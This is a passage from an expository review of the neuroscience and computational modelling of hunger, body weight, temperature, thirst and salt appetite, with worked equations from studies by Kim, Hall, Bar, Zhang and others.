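Hull thought of a drive as an unpleasant state that an animal acts to end, and some of the evidence on AgRP neurons supports this view. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided having these neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places that the experimenters had paired with silencing them. Mice also learned to avoid things paired with activating thirst neurons. This evidence suggests that animals learn to like foods partly because the foods reduce an unpleasant signal.

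The 2016 stimulation experiments suggest the opposite. Mice did not press a lever to turn their AgRP neurons off, but they did press one to turn them on if food had been present during training. Mice trained without food hardly pressed at all. In another test, eight mice could choose between calorie-free strawberry and orange gels. After four days on which the less popular flavour always followed stimulation of the AgRP neurons, the mice preferred that flavour.

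Both sets of results can be true if hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes food more rewarding, which is close to Berridge's view. The drive equation includes both effects, but they cancel. In the previous section's worked example, raising the food deficit from 2 to 3 takes away 5 units of reward, and the next unit of food gives back exactly 5, so the animal gains nothing by pressing a lever that makes it hungry. The mice pressed it anyway, just as the rats worked for electrical stimulation that made them eat.

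### Need and motivation as separate quantities

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, built a model in which a falling signal can feed a rising urge. It starts from Keramati and Gutkin's theory and splits hunger into two quantities. Need, N, is the current deficit, D, plus the change that the animal predicts, PC:

N(t) = D(t) + PC(t)

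An expected meal makes PC negative, so need falls before the animal has eaten anything. If the meal disappears, PC rises again and so does need. Motivation, M, accumulates need over time and loses a fixed amount, the leak, at every moment:

M(t) = ∫ [a · N(s) − Leak] ds, from s = t₀ to t

Here t₀ is the moment the animal gains access to the food, and a sets how quickly need builds into motivation. Behaviour starts when M exceeds a threshold, K, and stops when M falls below it.

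In their simulations, Kim and colleagues set a to 0.0015, the leak to 0.001 per time step and the threshold to 0.5. The run below uses those numbers for a hungry mouse behind a door, with need values invented for illustration.

| Stage | Steps | Need | Change in motivation per step | Motivation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens and the mouse waits | 1,000 | 1.0 | +0.0005 | 0.50 |
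| It sets off | 200 | 0.9 | +0.00035 | 0.57 |
| It nears the food | 200 | 0.7 | +0.00005 | 0.58 |
| It eats | 114 | 0.2 | −0.0007 | 0.50 |

Need falls at every stage after the first, while motivation keeps rising until the mouse eats and then drains gradually. With these settings, motivation grows only while need is above two-thirds (0.001 divided by 0.0015). A mouse whose need dropped to zero at the sight of food would start losing motivation immediately, so in this model it matters that AgRP neurons keep firing a little, or that the leak is slow.

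Accumulating need, instead of acting on it directly, may help an animal reach food sooner. Kim and colleagues simulated an agent that moved whenever its need was above the threshold. In one version, setting off improves the agent's forecast and lowers its need, which can make it stop, and stopping makes the forecast worse again. Agents that acted directly on need reached the food later than agents that accumulated it, though some of that delay probably comes from the simulation's rule that every stop must last at least 50 steps. But the researchers note that where both food and competitors are plentiful, an animal does well to accumulate little and move early.

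### Four tests in mice

To find these quantities in the brain, Kim and colleagues recorded from AgRP neurons and from neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that carry receptors for leptin. Activating either group makes mice eat. The researchers arranged four events, two that signaled that food was coming and two that took it away.

| Event | Need should | Motivation should | Mice (AgRP, leptin-receptor) |
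|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse leaves its shelter to look for a snack | fall | rise | 4, 4 |
| It touches the snack | fall | rise | 4, 4 |
| The experimenter shuts it away from the snack | rise | stay the same | 5, 4 |
| It gives up on a tray hung out of reach | rise | drop to zero | 4, 5 |

AgRP activity matched the need column in all four tests, and leptin-receptor activity matched the motivation column. The researchers also fitted both models to each set of recordings and compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra adjustable parameters. The need model was the better fit for the AgRP neurons, and the motivation model for the leptin-receptor neurons.

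The four tests don't exclude a simpler explanation. AgRP neurons mostly inhibit other cells, so if they inhibit the leptin-receptor neurons, activity there could just be the inverse of need. In the simple tests, an inverted need model described the leptin-receptor neurons about as well as the motivation model did. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a longer test in which a mouse left its shelter, crossed the chamber, ate the snack and was then shut in. Inverted need should fall when the door closes, while motivation should already have fallen when the mouse finished eating and should not change at the door. Fits to single trials from six AgRP mice and four leptin-receptor mice favoured need for the first group and motivation for the second. The fit improved when the researchers allowed a delay of up to eight seconds for food still in the mouth.

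The model also predicts that artificially stimulating need should affect eating gradually and outlast the stimulation, because the accumulator has to fill and then drains slowly. Stimulating motivation should take effect at once and end when the stimulation does. Kim and colleagues stimulated each group of neurons for ten seconds as well-fed mice approached a cheese-flavoured snack. Mice with stimulated AgRP neurons kept eating after the laser went off, while mice with stimulated leptin-receptor neurons stopped immediately.

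This is a good result for a small model, but the samples are small and several of the predictions were likely to succeed anyway. The 2015 recordings had already shown AgRP activity falling at the sight of food and rising when the food disappeared, and earlier studies had found both patterns of eating after stimulation. In the hanging-tray test, the fitting procedure required each model to return to its starting value when the mouse gave up, which partly built in the direction of the change. The longer test is stronger evidence because the timing of events varied from trial to trial and the rival models had to fit that variation.

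Arousal also complicates the simple tests. When Kosar and colleagues played a sudden noise to hungry mice that were licking milkshake, AgRP activity fell and the mice licked less, although the noise had nothing to do with food. Both effects were much weaker in mice without orexin neurons, a group of hypothalamic cells that become active during arousal. AgRP activity therefore doesn't reflect need alone. Kim and colleagues had used electric shocks to train mice for the test in which they left their shelter, so some of the drop as a mouse ventured out could reflect alarm. Arousal is a less likely explanation for the results of the shutting-in test. The experimenter chased or pushed the mice into the shelter, and the resulting arousal should have lowered AgRP activity, but the activity rose.

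The laser experiments raise a more basic difficulty for the model, in which accumulation begins when the animal gains access to food. Mice stimulated with no food in sight ate heavily when it arrived half an hour later, so something must build up before the animal has a particular goal. Neuropeptide Y is an obvious candidate for this earlier store, and its effect fades over tens of minutes. Kim and colleagues limit their definition to motivation for a known goal and leave the urge to explore for later work. A fuller model would probably need to include both.

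### Where the forecast comes from

The need equation adds a present deficit to a prediction but leaves out how either reaches the AgRP neurons. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, found a source for the prediction in cells that express the gene *Sim2*. These cells are in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus. They excite AgRP neurons directly, and mice eat more when researchers activate the *Sim2* cells.

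In hungry mice, activity in the Sim2 neurons fell within seconds of food appearing, before the mice touched it. The researchers then took food away at lights-out, when mice normally begin to eat, and AgRP activity rose within an hour. Levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin had not changed significantly by then, so the hormones of the standard account can't easily explain the rise. Sim2 activity climbed faster, and when they silenced the Sim2 neurons, the rise in AgRP activity came nearly two hours later.

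AgRP neurons seem to respond to a failed search for food. Walker and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into a device for each small pellet, then stopped delivering pellets for a whole night. The mice poked rapidly at first and gradually gave up. AgRP activity rose as the poking declined, and it jumped after individual pokes that brought no food. When the researchers removed food in the afternoon instead, activity still peaked early in the night, when the mice would have wanted to eat.

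Silencing the Sim2 neurons after a whole night without food did not reduce how much the mice ate in the next three hours. By then they had a real energy deficit, and hormones or other signals could presumably keep the AgRP neurons active without the forecast. That fits the need equation well, in which need is the sum of the deficit and the forecast, so removing the forecast still leaves the deficit. But the forecast also affects everyday eating. When mice always had food available, permanently silencing their Sim2 neurons made them eat less for months, and the males gained much less weight.

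### Why hunger does not make everything more rewarding

Need and motivation still have to affect what an animal finds rewarding. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) traced a route from AgRP neurons to the midbrain's dopamine neurons. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of it, while switching AgRP neurons on with a drug.

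Average dopamine levels did not rise with nothing else in the cage, but the dopamine response to chow was much larger than usual. A new chocolate-flavoured food produced only a modest response the first time and a much larger one after the mice had eaten it, so the boost depends on familiarity with the food. Silencing AgRP neurons in underfed mice reduced the response to chow, which shows that natural hunger also increases the response through these neurons.

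The dopamine also affected how much the mice ate. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons for about the first five minutes after the food arrived, the mice ate less over the half-hour session. Silencing them ten minutes later made no difference. When the researchers silenced the neurons only as a mouse came near the food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less.

AgRP neurons have no direct connection to these dopamine neurons, so the effect has to pass through other cells. In brain slices, with 31 cells recorded from 12 mice, dopamine neurons received 0.62 spontaneous inhibitory signals a second if the experimenters had activated AgRP neurons an hour earlier, and 1.32 if they had not. The reduction is 53 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 19 to 73 per cent. The effect appears to pass through the paraventricular nucleus, where neuropeptide Y quietens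 cells that carry one of its receptors. Bacharach and colleagues propose that those cells normally drive the inhibition of the dopamine neurons, but they have not yet tested this.

Activating AgRP neurons made the dopamine response to cocaine smaller in mice, even though less inhibition ought to make dopamine neurons respond more to anything good. The response to a plastic tube also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. The cocaine result comes from artificial activation in mice that had not gone hungry, so it doesn't show directly what an ordinary fast would do.

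These findings bear on the idea that the brain has a common currency, a single scale for comparing the value of food, water, company and everything else. Giving a reinforcement learning agent a single reward number relies on the same assumption. If hunger simply made all rewards more valuable, both food and cocaine should have gained value. The results rule that out, and they also count against the idea that each reward has a fixed value regardless of the animal's state.

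They don't rule out a common scale on which the value of each reward changes with the state of the body. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, thirst lowers the reward from food. Hunger could lower the value of cocaine in the same way if cocaine met some other need, but it repairs no known deficit. The bonus that Keramati and Gutkin added for palatable food wouldn't help either, because it does not shrink as hunger grows. The formula gets the direction of hunger's effect right only if a modeller invents a need for the drug to meet.

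These needs seem to share at least some brain circuitry. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018), in *Parallels and Overlap*, review evidence that hunger, thirst and salt appetite all act on the same dopamine system. Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, found that drugs and natural rewards engage overlapping groups of neurons in the nucleus accumbens. Bacharach and colleagues leave open whether hunger acts on dopamine cells that respond only to food, or on general-purpose cells by strengthening their food-related inputs. If the cells respond only to food, total dopamine in the nucleus accumbens would combine several signals, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a single measure of reward. Recording from individual dopamine neurons while fasted mice receive both food and cocaine would help determine which kind of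 cell hunger acts on.

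## Body weight and body temperature: is there a set point at all?

AgRP neurons help explain why a mouse eats now, but not why an adult's weight stays much the same for years. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, estimate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe gains about half a kilogram a year. If the gain is fat tissue, he takes in only 0.27 per cent more energy than he uses, a daily surplus about equal to the energy needed to walk 150 metres. But intake and expenditure often differ widely from day to day, and a body with no target weight can also hold a steady weight, so this small surplus doesn't show that his brain stores a target and defends it with great precision.

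### Four explanations of a steady weight

In 1953 Kennedy proposed that the brain compares a signal from fat tissue with a set point, and that any gap changes how much the animal eats or burns. Leptin, discovered in 1994, fits this proposal well. Fat tissue releases more leptin as the tissue grows, and people born without working leptin eat enormous amounts and become severely obese. Animals also resist forced weight gain. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes two rhesus monkeys that ate nothing for up to 35 days after prolonged overfeeding.

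The set-point model has more trouble explaining the rise in obesity since the 1980s. People tend to gain weight at college, after marrying, and after moving from Asia to western countries. Defenders can say that these people's set points moved, but Speakman and colleagues reply that a target that depends on marital status is not "set". Extra leptin also causes less weight loss than the model predicts. *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) describes a trial in which the loss was only moderate and highly variable, even with blood leptin at 19 times the placebo group's level. Supporters attribute this to leptin resistance, a reduced response to the hormone in people with obesity.

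The settling-point model has no stored target. Its usual illustration is a lake whose outflow increases with its depth. More rain raises the water until the outflow matches the rain, and then the level is steady again. In the body, food is the rain, fat is the water, and energy expenditure is the outflow, because a heavier body uses more energy. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70-kilogram person who eats and uses 12 megajoules a day (about 2,900 kcal) and then cuts down to 9. Weight falls, and expenditure falls with it until it also reaches 9 and the loss stops. If the person goes back to eating 12, weight returns to where it started. It looks as if the body defended its old weight, but the person only went back to the old diet. (Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues call this purely passive version "dynamic equilibrium" and use "settling point" for a model with a weak active response.)

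This model easily explains why plentiful food makes people heavier, but it can't explain how they regain weight after starvation. In the Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues published in 1950, volunteers of normal weight lost 25 per cent of their body weight on a very low-calorie diet. When the restriction ended, they regained weight faster than a return to their old meals would explain. A later analysis linked their overeating partly to the psychological effects of restriction and partly to how much fat and lean tissue they had lost.

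The dual-intervention-point model has two boundaries instead of one target weight. The body resists further loss below the lower boundary and further gain above the upper one. Between them, in a "zone of indifference", weight depends on food supply and habits. As evidence, Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, cite the 0.3 to 0.5 kg that Americans gain on average over the winter holidays and do not lose afterwards. They also argue that the model makes the concept of leptin resistance unnecessary, because if the brain treats low leptin as a sign of starvation, there is no reason to expect high leptin to reduce eating.

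Speakman and Elmquist suggest that starvation and disease shaped the lower boundary of body weight, while predators shaped the upper one. Once early humans had reduced the danger from predators, random mutations could raise the upper boundary more in some people than in others. This would explain why only some people become obese where food is plentiful, but the hypothesis is hard to test.

Bar, Karin and colleagues (2023), in *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism*, combine active feedback with a level that can move. They draw two lines on a graph of food intake and body fat. The diet line shows how much fat an animal ends up with on each fixed ration, so it slopes upwards. The appetite line shows how much the animal eats in a day at each level of fat when food is unlimited, so it slopes downwards. Fat is stable only where the lines cross, at the operating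 point. Let F be fat and u be intake, both relative to normal. With round numbers close to those Bar and colleagues fitted to rats, the lines are

F = 1.5u − 0.5  and  u = 1/F

and they cross at F = 1, u = 1.

With exercise, the same ration supports less fat. If the diet line drops to F = 1.5u − 0.8, the crossing moves to F = 0.89 and u = 1.13, so the animal becomes thinner while eating more. Leptin resistance raises appetite at every level of fat. If the appetite line becomes u = 1.3/F, the crossing moves to F = 1.17 and u = 1.11, so fat and intake both rise. Intake overshoots at first, jumping to 1.3 on the first day, while fat is still at 1, and then falling to 1.11 as fat builds up.

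Bar and colleagues compared these rules with 90 interventions from 67 publications on rodents. Exercise, cold and an overactive thyroid moved fat and intake in opposite directions, while leptin treatments, gastric bypass and more varied food moved them in the same direction. In a few studies the timing did not fit the rules, including three in which animals with a running wheel ate less at first. These were all existing results, but Bar and colleagues also propose a new experiment, in which two groups of animals would be brought to the same body fat, one by cold and the other by a drug that acts like leptin. Intake should climb steadily in the cold group, while in the drug group it should dip before settling at a lower level.

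### Tests that would separate the models

The models differ most clearly in how they expect people of different weights to respond to losing or gaining some.

| Model | Active response to losing weight | Active response to gaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | Similar in thin people and people with obesity | Strong in healthy people, uncertain in people with obesity |
| Settling point (passive version) | None | None |
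| Dual intervention point | Stronger in very thin people, who are near their lower boundary | None below the upper boundary, strong above it |
| Operating point | Similar in thin people and people with obesity | Strong in healthy people |

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose a fasting experiment comparing healthy people who are naturally very thin with people who have obesity. Both groups would fast for a day or two and then eat freely, while researchers measured how quickly each group made up the deficit. A faster recovery in the thin group would favour the dual-intervention-point model. The existing evidence is mixed. During a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people, as that model would suggest, but they also have a larger rise in fatty acids and ketones, which tend to suppress appetite.

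Speakman and Hall (2023), in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, write that experiments to distinguish between the models are "sorely required". Such experiments are scarce partly because nobody knows whether the body regulates fat, lean tissue, glycogen (the carbohydrate store in liver and muscle) or something else. A test of fat regulation would need weeks of over- or underfeeding, while a test of glycogen regulation might need only days. Thin people also lose more lean tissue per kilogram of weight lost, so the same weight loss may not disturb their bodies in the same way as it does larger people's. If everyone fasts for the same time, larger people build up a larger energy deficit, but matching the deficits requires different fasting times.

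Appetising food can also hide the effect. In a 2024 study, people chose freely from 40 items in vending machines, and they ate no more after a day's fast than after a day of normal eating. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues therefore recommend bland food for such experiments. Animals cannot easily replace people in them, because the dual-intervention-point model holds that the boundaries moved apart during human evolution.

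Overfeeding studies are even harder to interpret. In American and British studies from the 1980s and 1990s, lean and obese people gained similar amounts of weight from the same surplus, but in an Edinburgh study done in the 1950s and published in 1963, the lean people gained less. The dual-intervention-point model can explain both results. Plentiful food might have brought everyone close to their upper boundary by the 1980s, while in the 1950s only lean people might have been close to theirs. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues admit that this is speculative. Until researchers can measure how strongly an environment promotes weight gain, the model can be made to fit either outcome after the fact.

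A more direct objection is that many people with obesity struggle to lose even 5 per cent of their weight, although they should be far above any lower boundary. One reply is that dieters feel hungry because they know they are restricting themselves. *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence against this reply. It analysed a 52-week trial in which 153 patients took canagliflozin, a drug that makes the body lose glucose in urine. The patients were not directly aware of losing these calories, yet for each kilogram they lost, they ate about 100 kcal a day more than before. The researchers calculated intake from weight instead of measuring it, and the figure is an average. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a wide zone in which the body does not respond to weight loss.

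### How hard appetite pushes back

Hall (2024), in *Physiology of the weight-loss plateau*, uses this feedback to explain why every obesity treatment eventually stops producing weight loss. His equation for the change in daily energy intake is

ΔI = −P − k·ΔW

Here ΔW is the change in weight in kilograms, negative when a person loses weight. P is the treatment's steady push towards eating less, in kcal a day, and k is how much appetite increases daily intake for each kilogram lost. Without treatment, k is about 95 kcal a day per kilogram.

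Expenditure also falls as people get lighter, by an amount ε for each kilogram. Weight stops changing when intake has fallen by as much as expenditure:

−P − k·ΔW = ε·ΔW, so ΔW = −P / (k + ε)

Hall fitted P and k to average weight curves from published trials. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are drugs that imitate gut hormones and reduce appetite.

| Treatment | P | k | ε | Long-term loss (kg) | Time constant (days) |
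|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction | 830 | 82 | 24 | 7.8 | 91 |
| Semaglutide | 1,300 | 49 | 19 | 19.1 | 160 |
| Tirzepatide | 1,560 | 48 | 19 | 23.2 | 162 |
| Gastric bypass | 3,600 | 58 | 19 | 47.2 | 147 |

(A preprint of the same work, Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, put ε at about 25. That value gives losses of about 8, 18, 21 and 43 kg.)

The calorie-restriction row shows why dieting is discouraging. At the plateau, appetite has added back 82 × 7.8, or about 640 kcal a day. People still making the same 830 kcal effort as on the first day are eating only about 190 kcal a day less than before the diet.

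If k were zero, appetite would not increase as weight fell, and the same effort would produce a loss of 830/24, or about 35 kg, as the settling-point model predicts. A very large k would hold weight almost fixed, as a strict set point would. Speakman and Hall therefore describe the two models as opposite ends of a scale of feedback strength. Since k is three to five times as large as ε in dieters, people who lose weight seem to be much nearer the set-point end.

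The value of k also determines how long weight loss continues. Let ρ be the energy in each kilogram of weight change, roughly 10,000 kcal. With a constant P, weight follows

ΔW(t) = −[P / (k + ε)] · (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ = ρ / (k + ε)

The time constant τ does not depend on P, so a stronger push increases the total loss without delaying the plateau. A smaller k increases the loss and also delays the plateau, because each lost kilogram brings back less appetite and a person has to lose more weight before appetite and lower expenditure cancel the push. If tirzepatide left k at 95, the same push would produce a loss of only about 14 kg. Weight reaches 95 per cent of its final change after about three time constants, which is nine months for calorie restriction and 16 months for tirzepatide. In the full model, people on tirzepatide eat an estimated 1,200 kcal a day less at three months but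 only 500 less at two years (Healio, 2024).

Hall's conclusion that the drugs weaken feedback is plausible, but he infers it from the shape of the weight curves. Measured food intake closely matched the model for calorie restriction, but no such measurements were available for the two drugs. People on semaglutide also lost less fat than the model predicted. When Hall adjusted the model to fit their fat loss as well, k fell from 49 to 31. The model describes group averages and does not identify the signal the brain uses to detect lost weight.

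It also cannot produce regain while P and k stay fixed, because the exponential term keeps shrinking and weight keeps approaching the plateau. To explain regain, a modeller has to let something else change, such as how well people keep to a diet, how they respond to a drug, or what food surrounds them. Hall did this for part of a separate diet trial, letting the push decline over the first year to 78 per cent of its starting value, in line with what participants reported eating, which made the plateau come earlier.

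Stopping a drug is a harder test of the equation. If P drops to zero and k returns to 95, the equation predicts that about 98 per cent of the weight lost on tirzepatide will return within a year. Even if k stayed at 48, the figure would be 89 per cent. *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Budini, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pooled six trials of this family of drugs, with 3,236 participants, and found that people had regained 60 per cent of the lost weight after a year. It estimates that regain levels off at about 75 per cent, but this extrapolates beyond the data. Regain may be smaller than predicted because appetite pushes less strongly during regain, because people keep some new habits, or because the weight that the body defends has fallen. Average weight curves alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

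In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the choice of model changes the shape of the drive. With a set point, the drive is lowest at a single weight, while with two intervention points it is equally low at every weight between them, so gaining or losing a kilogram within that range brings no reward. Many researchers also suspect that people resist losing weight more strongly than gaining it, which would make the drive steeper below the target than above it, unlike Keramati and Gutkin's symmetrical curve.

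### Temperature without a central thermostat

Body temperature seems a better case for a set point than body weight, since people usually keep their core temperature within a few tenths of a degree. In the traditional account, the brain combines readings from the skin and the core into one temperature, compares it with a stored target, and directs the body's responses accordingly. Romanovsky (2006) rejects this account in *Thermoregulation*. He argues that shivering, sweating, changes in skin blood flow and behaviour each have their own circuit and start at their own combination of skin and core temperatures.

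In Romanovsky's account, which builds on a proposal by Kobayashi, a sensory neuron starts firing when its temperature crosses a threshold. A chain of other neurons connects it to the cells that produce the response, and when enough sensory neurons fire, the animal shivers or sweats. No part of the circuit has to calculate an average temperature or compare it with a target.

Similarly, suppose a room has a heater that switches on below 19°C and a separate fan that switches on above 23°C. The room will usually stay between those temperatures, although neither device has a target of 21°C or any connection to the other. They are coordinated only because both affect the same air. Nerve recordings support this arrangement in animals, since the nerves that control blood vessels in the tail and back skin, and heat production in brown fat, all respond to cooling at clearly different thresholds.

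The body also responds to skin temperature. Skin cools before the core does, so a person can start to shiver while the core is still at its normal temperature. This simple kind of anticipation requires no training, unlike the rats' learned warming before an ethanol injection.

Romanovsky would replace the term "set point" with "balance point", meaning the temperature at which all the processes balance. His reason is that people associate "set point" with a single controller. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, defend the older term but accept most of his argument. Like him, they reject a single target. They use "set-point" for the threshold at which each response begins. In their view, the system works to reach thermal equilibrium, where the body neither gains nor loses heat overall, and the temperature at which this happens can vary.

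A steady weight or temperature does not have to equal any target, even in a system that has one. Suppose sweating begins at 37°C and removes an extra 100 watts of heat for every 0.1°C above that. Exercise that adds 300 watts will raise body temperature to 37.3°C, where sweating removes the added heat. The temperature then stays above the threshold until the exercise ends. Hall's equation has the same structure, with the lasting change equal to the disturbance divided by the strength of the feedback.

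The balance point can serve as the set point in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. But the formula has only one set point for temperature, so changing it should affect shivering, sweating and the search for shade together. If each response had its own threshold, one could change without the others. A drug or injury that shifted the threshold for sweating but not the one for shivering would be evidence against a single set point.

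### Fever and torpor

A runner and a patient with a fever may both have a temperature of 39°C. The runner sweats, while the patient, if the fever is still rising, shivers and reaches for a blanket. The usual explanation is that fever raises the set point, so the patient's body responds to 39°C as if it were too cold. Mitchell and colleagues count this explanation among the advantages of the set-point concept.

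However, fever does not prove that there is a single stored target. Romanovsky describes warm-sensitive neurons at the front of the hypothalamus. When these neurons become more active, the body automatically sheds heat, and when they become less active, it produces and conserves heat. A signal that made them less active at every temperature would therefore start shivering and hold back sweating, raising several thresholds together without changing a stored number. Behaviour may need a further explanation, because when Romanovsky wrote, researchers knew little about which neurons make an animal seek warmth.

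In torpor, some small mammals and birds save energy by letting their metabolism and body temperature fall for hours, and hibernating animals do so for days or weeks at a time. A hibernating ground squirrel can cool to within a few degrees of its burrow's temperature, but it produces heat if its body gets dangerously cold, so it is still regulating its temperature, but at a much lower level. Mice can enter torpor when they run short of food, so the target for one bodily quantity can depend on the state of another. A fixed list of set points leaves out this dependence.

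Moving targets complicate the definition of reward. If the drive is the square of the temperature gap and a fever raises the target from 37 to 39°C, the drive jumps from 0 to 4 before the body has changed. Warming by one degree then earns a reward of 3, and the next degree earns 1. Keramati and Gutkin's stability proof still works if the initial jump counts as a punishment of 4. But then an agent that could choose its own target could collect the same 4 points without warming up, by moving the target to its present temperature. A modeller has to prevent this by supplying a rule for when the target moves, such as allowing torpor only when energy is low.

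## Thirst and salt: when the same thing changes from bad to good

Researchers still argue about whether the body stores targets for weight and temperature, but they know roughly where the brain measures the blood's osmolality, its concentration of salt and other dissolved substances. The main sensor is the lamina terminalis, a thin sheet of tissue at the front edge of the hypothalamus. Parts of it lie outside the blood-brain barrier. When the blood becomes too concentrated, some neurons in the lamina terminalis become more active and the animal looks for water. The brain also releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete less water.

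### Thirst runs ahead of the blood

Water takes time to pass from the gut into the blood, but the brain responds to a drink almost immediately. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes recordings from mice in Bradford Lowell's laboratory. Neurons in the lamina terminalis that drive thirst and stimulate vasopressin release became less active as soon as the mice drank, and even when the mice saw someone put down a bowl of water. Inhibitory neurons in the same area became more active. Both groups connect directly to the cells that release vasopressin, so those cells also became less active before the blood had measurably changed.

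Eating has the opposite effect. An animal feels thirsty after several bites, before the food has made its blood more concentrated. The vasopressin cells also become more active during a meal, before osmolality rises, though the sight of food alone does not affect them. This signal seems to come from an unidentified group of cells in the arcuate nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that contains the AgRP neurons. The lamina terminalis responded too slowly during eating to be the source.

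These are further examples of allostasis, and as with the AgRP neurons, it is unclear why the mouse still walks to the bowl. This is harder to explain for thirst, because stimulating thirst neurons in advance does not have the lasting effect that stimulating hunger neurons does. Yang and colleagues suggest that separate cells in the lamina terminalis might control drinking and vasopressin. This is hard to test because any intervention there changes thirst, drinking and vasopressin together.

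### The salt lever

Thirst changes how attractive water is, whereas a shortage of salt can make an animal seek out something it used to find disgusting. *Reward Bases* recounts a 2013 experiment in which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested whether this change extends to a signal for salt. One lever slid out in front of a rat just before sugar solution flowed into its mouth, and another slid out just before intensely salty water did. The rats learned to approach the first lever and avoid the second.

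Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that together mimic severe salt deficiency, a condition the animals had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached it at once, although they had not tasted salt since the injections.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) reports a similar experiment with tones, using water three times as salty as the sea. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, a region through which many of the brain's reward signals pass. In normal rats, only the tone that predicted sugar produced strong firing. Once the rats were salt-deficient, the tone that predicted salt produced at least as much. The responses to the sugar tone and to a third tone that predicted nothing did not change, so the deficiency had not simply made the rats more excitable.

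### Why one stored value is not enough

A standard reinforcement learning agent stores one value, V, for each cue. Suppose training has brought the salt lever's V to −1. Salt deficiency does not change V, because V changes only through prediction errors. Even if salt now had a reward of +0.5, an agent that corrects a tenth of the error with each taste would still have a negative V after ten tastes, whereas the rats reversed their response to the lever without needing to taste the salt again.

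Storing a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state does not help either. The rats had never seen the salt lever while short of salt, so that combination would have no learned value.

The usual form of homeostatic reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022), an agent chose between drinking saltwater and doing nothing. It started with a severe deficit, and after about 20 trials it was drinking almost every time. It passed its set point at about trial 80 and learned to stop, then started drinking again at about trial 140, when its sodium had drifted down.

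The model also reproduces several results from mice. Infusing saltwater into the stomachs of salt-deficient mice barely changes how much of it they drink, but they drink less if they have a salty taste in their mouths throughout the test. The simulated agent did the same because it uses taste to predict how its sodium level will change. When the model included both water and sodium, a sodium-deficient agent chose mostly saltwater, while a thirsty one chose mostly water but also drank some saltwater, as mice do.

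But the agent chooses using a stored value for each action, which changes only after a drink, even though the reward for drinking saltwater changes as soon as the body does. Uchida and colleagues accept that their model therefore cannot switch preferences immediately and may need another mechanism. They point to a group of brainstem neurons that suppress salt appetite. The model treats this suppression as a fixed penalty on drinking saltwater, and removing the penalty made the agent drink more of it, as silencing the neurons did in mice. If salt deficiency lifted the penalty, salt would become more attractive without any learning.

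Alternatively, the rat may plan ahead, remembering that the lever leads to salt and working out what salt is worth to it now. *Reward Bases* does not rule this out, but points out that fruit flies also adjust learned behaviour to their needs without a cortex, the part of the mammalian brain that researchers usually associate with such planning. Planning also does not explain how the rat knows that salt is good for a salt-deficient animal, since no experience had taught it this. Any explanation has to include some innate connection between the deficiency and salt.

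### Changing the value at the moment of choice

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned value and let the body alter it whenever the cue appears. Incentive salience, the "wanting" that a cue triggers, is

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the learned reward associated with the present cue, γ is the discount factor, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of whatever comes next. The factor κ (kappa) represents the body's state. It equals 1 if the state is the same as during training, is greater than 1 if the appetite has grown, and lies between 0 and 1 if it has shrunk. The adjusted reward, r̃, has two forms:

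r̃ = κr  or  r̃ = r + ln κ

In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the learned value of an unpleasant taste approaches −1.3. If nothing of value follows the salt, the second term of the equation is zero and the two forms give these results:

| κ | Multiplying: κ × (−1.3) | Adding: −1.3 + ln κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

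With a positive κ, only the additive form can turn a negative value positive, and it does so here when κ exceeds about 3.7. Under the multiplicative form, a salt-deficient rat would dislike the salt lever even more. A negative κ would make the value positive, but Zhang and colleagues reject it because it would also reverse the ranking of similar things. If three strengths of salt were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the worst one the best. They think it more realistic for the least bad option to remain the best.

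Evidence supports the multiplicative form when the sign stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained rats with two cues in a row, followed by sugar, and then gave some of them amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity. In the equation, κ acts only on the reward that is about to arrive. With a reward of 1, γ at 0.9 and κ at 2, the second cue's value rises from 1 to 2 while the first's stays at 0.9. As the equation predicts, amphetamine selectively strengthened the ventral pallidum's response to the second cue.

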